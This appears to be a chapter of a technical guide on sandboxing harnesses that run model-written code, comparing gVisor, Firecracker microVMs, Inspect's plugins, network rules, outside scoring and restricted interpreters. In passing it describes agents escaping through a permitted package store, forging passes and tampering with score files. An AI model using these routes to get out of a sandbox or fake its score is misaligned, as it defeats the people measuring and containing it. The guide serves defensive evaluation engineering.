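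In 2021, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used gVisor as the main protection for the host when they tested Codex, the programming model for which OpenAI created HumanEval. The tests ran on Kubernetes and cloud services. To protect neighbouring machines, they added firewall rules that blocked every connection in or out except those needed to control the experiment. The rules were based on eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checking programs inside the kernel. Dyff, the platform that Rabin and colleagues tested, similarly combines gVisor with a closed network.

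OpenAI therefore had a strong sandbox, but developers who copied its published harness got only the guard and a warning. Even the full sandbox wouldn't have protected the score in the published harness, because the process that runs the model's code also records whether the code passed.

### MicroVMs

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The processor's virtualisation features keep the microVM's memory separate from the host's, and a program on the host supplies its few devices, such as a disk. Model-written code inside the microVM makes its system calls to the microVM's kernel. Code that crashes or takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine and needs another flaw to reach the host.

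Amazon Web Services (AWS) built a widely used version called Firecracker. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains that cloud companies traditionally had to choose between virtual machines, which were secure but resource-heavy, and containers, which were light but less secure. AWS needed both qualities because it runs code from many customers on the same hardware. By 2020 Firecracker was handling trillions of requests a month. Much of that code comes from strangers, so this record is some reason for confidence, but it doesn't show whether Firecracker would contain a capable model that is trying to escape.

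The Morning Paper's *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of the research, puts memory overhead at about 3 megabytes per microVM, compared with 131 for QEMU, an older general-purpose program for running virtual machines. Each microVM has its own Firecracker process on the host. A wrapper called the jailer confines that process before the virtual machine starts, so code that broke into the process would face another barrier. Firecracker's main weakness at the time was slow disk access, which could matter for tasks that build large projects.

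A microVM provides the hypervisor that Britain's NCSC regards as a bare minimum. But it doesn't protect a key that the operator puts inside it, or prevent a false score if the tests run there too.

### Inspect's toolkit

Operators don't have to build all this themselves. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a set of sandboxing plugins for Inspect that AISI released in August 2025. Docker is the simplest option. A Kubernetes plugin runs larger environments, and a plugin for Proxmox, a system for managing virtual machines, gives stronger isolation for high-risk tests.

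Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. The model's code therefore runs in a separate process from the harness, whereas a harness that calls exec() directly runs that code in its own process. Custom tools and scorers also run outside the sandbox, except for the work they explicitly send to it. If a custom tool calls exec() in its own code, switching on a sandbox therefore gives no protection.

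UK AISI's guidance treats the model's tools, the host and the network as separate choices. A browsing test might need an open network and a well-protected host, while a test that only asks the model questions may need no code execution at all. AISI said in 2025 that its main concern was accidental damage, but it was also considering agents that might try to attack Inspect's Python code from inside the sandbox. Data leaving the sandbox is an obvious route for such an attack, so the harness has to treat it as hostile.

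### Networks and permitted services

Code isolated from the host can still use any network connection the operator has supplied. The safe default is no network, with connections added only when a task needs them. Inspect disables the network when it generates the Docker configuration itself. But a developer's own configuration replaces the generated one completely, and Docker allows internet access unless the configuration disables it. Someone who writes a configuration file only to raise the memory limit could open the network without noticing.

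An operator also has to treat each permitted service as exposed to attack. In the ExploitGym incident, agents without direct internet access got out through the package store they were allowed to use. Copying the necessary packages into the environment beforehand would remove the need for a live service. If a task still needs one, the service should have its own account with minimal rights and, ideally, no outside connection.

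Tools that run outside the sandbox count as permitted services too. Inspect's network setting applies only to processes in the container, so its web-search tool, which runs outside the container, can still reach the internet. A search could return a published answer, and the text of a query could leak a secret.

### Fresh environments and hidden answers

Inspect creates a new sandbox for each sample and removes it afterwards, so one program can't leave behind a changed file or a running process that affects the next. According to EvalScope's *Sandbox Execution*, that evaluation tool also creates a sandbox per sample for agent tasks, but it keeps a pool of long-lived sandboxes ready for HumanEval and similar problems. Reusing sandboxes saves time, but if the harness doesn't fully reset a sandbox between samples, a program that damages the Python installation could make later correct answers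 fail.

Giving each sample a fresh sandbox doesn't isolate samples that share a resource outside their sandboxes. The ExploitGym agents had separate containers but still exchanged messages through the package store.

The answers should also stay outside any environment the model can read, but a developer first has to find every copy. NetArena published the questions and answers for all 5,000 of its programming tasks in its public code repository, according to Wang and colleagues. An agent with the repository or an internet connection could look them up. Removing the repository from the sandbox and closing the network prevents that during a run, but doesn't help if the model saw the answers in training.

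### Scoring outside the sandbox

A safer harness than HumanEval's would keep the expected answers outside the sandbox and send in only the inputs. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list:

1. The harness sends an unsorted list into the sandbox.
2. The model's function runs there and prints its result as JSON, a plain text format for data.
3. The harness reads the text with a JSON parser, which can't run code.
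4. The harness compares the result with a sorted list that has never been in the sandbox.

The model's code can print anything, including the word "passed", but it can print the correct list only by computing or guessing it. Yes-or-no answers are easy to guess, so tasks with such answers need many inputs.

The harness has to parse the output without using eval() or pickle, a common Python format for saving objects, because a pickle file can contain instructions that run when a program loads it. The harness should also check the output's type and size, and count a missing or malformed result as a failure. Wang and colleagues found that when MLE-bench's scoring function raised an error, the harness recorded an empty score, which later code didn't treat as a failure.

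Truncated output can cause a similar problem. By default, Inspect keeps only the last 10 megabytes of each stream of a command's output and may not report that it has dropped the rest. A program that prints a lot could therefore push earlier results out of the record. UK AISI advises developers to write long results to a file and read the file instead.

Software repairs are much harder to score this way, because the project's tests normally load the code that the agent changed. The harness can copy the agent's changes into a fresh environment and run the tests there under a restricted account, but the changed code may still influence the test report, as it did in SWE-bench Pro's Python tasks. It would be safer to run the project as a separate program, send it requests from outside and compare the replies. That could work for a web server or a command-line tool, but developers would have to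 rewrite many existing tests.

Some current harnesses separate scoring even less. NVIDIA says its software checks an agent's work in the same sandbox the agent has modified. FrontierSWE does the same and reads the final score from a folder the agent can write to. Wang and colleagues call flaws like these "design choices to be undone", which fits their finding that repairs to individual routes soon failed.

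Their checklist includes submitting an agent that gives only empty answers, a test any developer can run easily. If the agent scores above zero on a task, that task's scoring is faulty.

### Interpreters that withhold access

The measures described so far confine a process that runs ordinary Python. A developer can also restrict the language itself, so that a program can perform only the operations the harness supplies. This approach is called capability restriction, and it is the opposite of ambient authority.

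Monty, an interpreter from Pydantic, takes this approach. According to Pydantic's *Security Model*, the interpreter contains no code that opens a host file, reads an environment variable, makes a network connection or starts a process. When a program tries to open a file, Monty pauses and passes a description of the request to a separate component, which can carry it out or refuse. By default the program gets only the clock and a source of randomness. A harness can add a read-only folder of test data, or one function that looks up a price.

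Monty lacks the dangerous functions that Pysandbox left in the interpreter and tried to hide. But the functions that the harness supplies run with the harness's full permissions. If a developer supplies a function that reads the file at any path it receives, the program can read any file the harness can. Pydantic tells developers to check the inputs to these functions like any other untrusted data.

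*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026), from the bank Capital One, instead restricts programs that run on ordinary Python. An operator lists the permitted kinds of statement, functions, packages and outside tools. STELP parses a program into a syntax tree, rejects forbidden elements, and runs the rest step by step with further checks and a time limit. This design is close to that of smolagents' local executor, which researchers escaped twice in 2025. STELP's safety similarly depends on whether its checks cover everything that a permitted object can reach.

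Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on HumanEval's 164 reference solutions and on 470 altered versions, to which a language model had added faults such as an endless loop or a call to eval(). People had checked the altered versions. STELP blocked all 470 unsafe programs and ran 98.1% of the safe ones, or about 161 of 164. A harness that counted the other three as wrong would lower a perfect score by almost two percentage points. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that looks for known patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

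These figures probably overstate how well STELP works. Shinde and colleagues started with the minimum permissions that the same safe programs needed, then adjusted the settings further. The faults were also set in advance, so the perfect block rate doesn't show how STELP would perform against a model that tries again after each refusal.

The best argument for restricted interpreters is that they are fast and let the operator permit a single function without deciding which of its underlying system calls are safe. In a separate test of 262 programs, STELP added 4.93 milliseconds on average, and less than 0.2 milliseconds for half the programs. The slowest took an extra 520 milliseconds. At the average rate, 32,800 programs would take less than three extra minutes, even if run one after another.

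The main practical objection to a restricted interpreter is that it can't run much of the software that models normally use. Programs running in Monty can't call compiled code, so they can't use the usual versions of Python's numerical libraries. STELP matched ordinary Python's output on all 361 programs in its correctness test, but Shinde and colleagues had chosen programs that STELP's settings allowed. Neither system would suit an agent that has to install packages and build a large project.

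A bug in the interpreter could also give the program access that the operator never granted. Pydantic pays people who find security flaws in Monty, and says that Monty includes no container, seccomp filter or virtual machine. Monty's Python version runs programs in a separate worker process with an empty environment. But code that took over the worker would have that process's access to the host. It could also see later programs, because Monty reuses a worker up to 1,000 times by default. Pydantic advises using a new worker each time when users don't trust one another.

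Monty's local version also sets no overall deadline for a worker unless the developer adds one. Shinde and colleagues recommend combining STELP with other defences. For a harness, that would mean running the restricted interpreter inside a container or microVM, so that code needs more than one bug to reach the host.

### The cost of 32,800 microVMs

Starting a microVM for every sample takes time, which could be a reason to settle for a filter. HumanEval has 164 problems, so drawing 200 samples for each means 32,800 runs.

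Amazon Web Services (2019) gave Firecracker's start time as under 125 milliseconds. The Morning Paper reports about 100 milliseconds, or 150 with the time taken to process the request, so 0.125 seconds is a fair middle value. Starting the microVMs one after another would take

32,800 × 0.125 = 4,100 seconds,

or about 68 minutes. With 64 workers, it would take

4,100 ÷ 64 ≈ 64 seconds.

One machine probably couldn't keep up with all 64 workers, because they would start 512 microVMs a second and AWS gave a rate of 150 per second for each host. At that rate, a single host would need 219 seconds (under four minutes) to start all the microVMs for the run, while OpenAI's sample run took about 16 minutes just to test the programs.

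However, a microVM that has started may not be ready to use. Alchemy (2026), which makes software for setting up cloud services, timed how long a tiny web server took to become usable on AWS's MicroVM service. Most starts took between 2 and 4 seconds. At 3 seconds each, 32,800 starts would take 27 hours one after another, or about 26 minutes split across 64 workers. Containers weren't reliably faster. Cloudflare's took around 2 seconds at the median but nearly 50 in the worst cases. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* advertises start times like those of an ordinary process, because gVisor has no guest kernel to boot.

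An operator can hide much of the delay by preparing new sandboxes while others are running, with each discarded after one sample. For an agent that works for an hour, a 3-second delay is less than 0.1% of the run, so start-up time is a weak reason to rely on a filter. Setting up and maintaining the isolation is probably a greater burden, and strict limits can make some tasks impossible, as the tests of coding agents showed.

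### What filters are still good for

A filter is more useful inside a sandbox, where the host's safety does not depend on it. There, a rule against deleting the whole working folder can save an agent's run from a careless command. If the rule misses a variation of that command, the operator loses a sample but the host is unharmed.

Filters can also flag runs for a person to read. Hermetic's *Dynamic Code Guard* describes an in-process guard that blocks direct calls to exec() and similar functions, for settings where generating new code during a run is suspicious in itself. It states that the guard doesn't catch code that Python compiled before the guard was installed. An alert from such a guard is worth investigating, but the lack of one doesn't show that the run was safe. Records of refused system calls and network connections are better evidence because they show what the program tried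 to do.

Refusing to run a program doesn't affect the score if the program would have failed anyway. For example, if Python can't parse an answer, the harness can mark it wrong without starting a microVM. The harness still needs to count other refusals separately.

The table shows what each measure can prevent when the operator has configured it correctly.

| Measure | Damage to the host | Theft of secrets | False score |
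|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword or line filter | Some accidents | Some accidents | Very little |
| Separate process with limits and an empty environment | Endless loops and runaway memory use | Keys in environment variables | Direct changes to the harness's memory |
| Unprivileged user and protected files | Changes to protected files | Keys in protected files | Reading answers or changing tests in protected files |
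| Seccomp | Actions that need a blocked system call | Reading files or using the network, if the list blocks those calls | Little if the tests share the process |
| Container without extra privileges | Most damage, unless the kernel has a flaw | Files outside the container | Little if the tests run inside |
| gVisor | Most damage, including many attacks on the host's kernel | Files outside the sandbox | Little if the tests run inside |
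| MicroVM | Nearly all damage, even if its own kernel fails | Files outside the virtual machine | Little if the tests run inside |
| No network | Attacks on other machines | Sending secrets directly to an outsider | Looking up answers online |
| Fresh environment per sample | Processes left running | Secrets left by earlier samples | Tampering that carries over to later samples |
| Answers kept outside | None | Theft of the answers | Copying the answers |
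| Outside scoring with outputs parsed as data | Attacks that run code in the scorer | Secrets that the scorer holds | Most forged passes |
| Restricted interpreter | Operations the harness hasn't supplied, unless there is a bug | Files and keys the harness hasn't supplied, unless there is a bug | Little without outside scoring |
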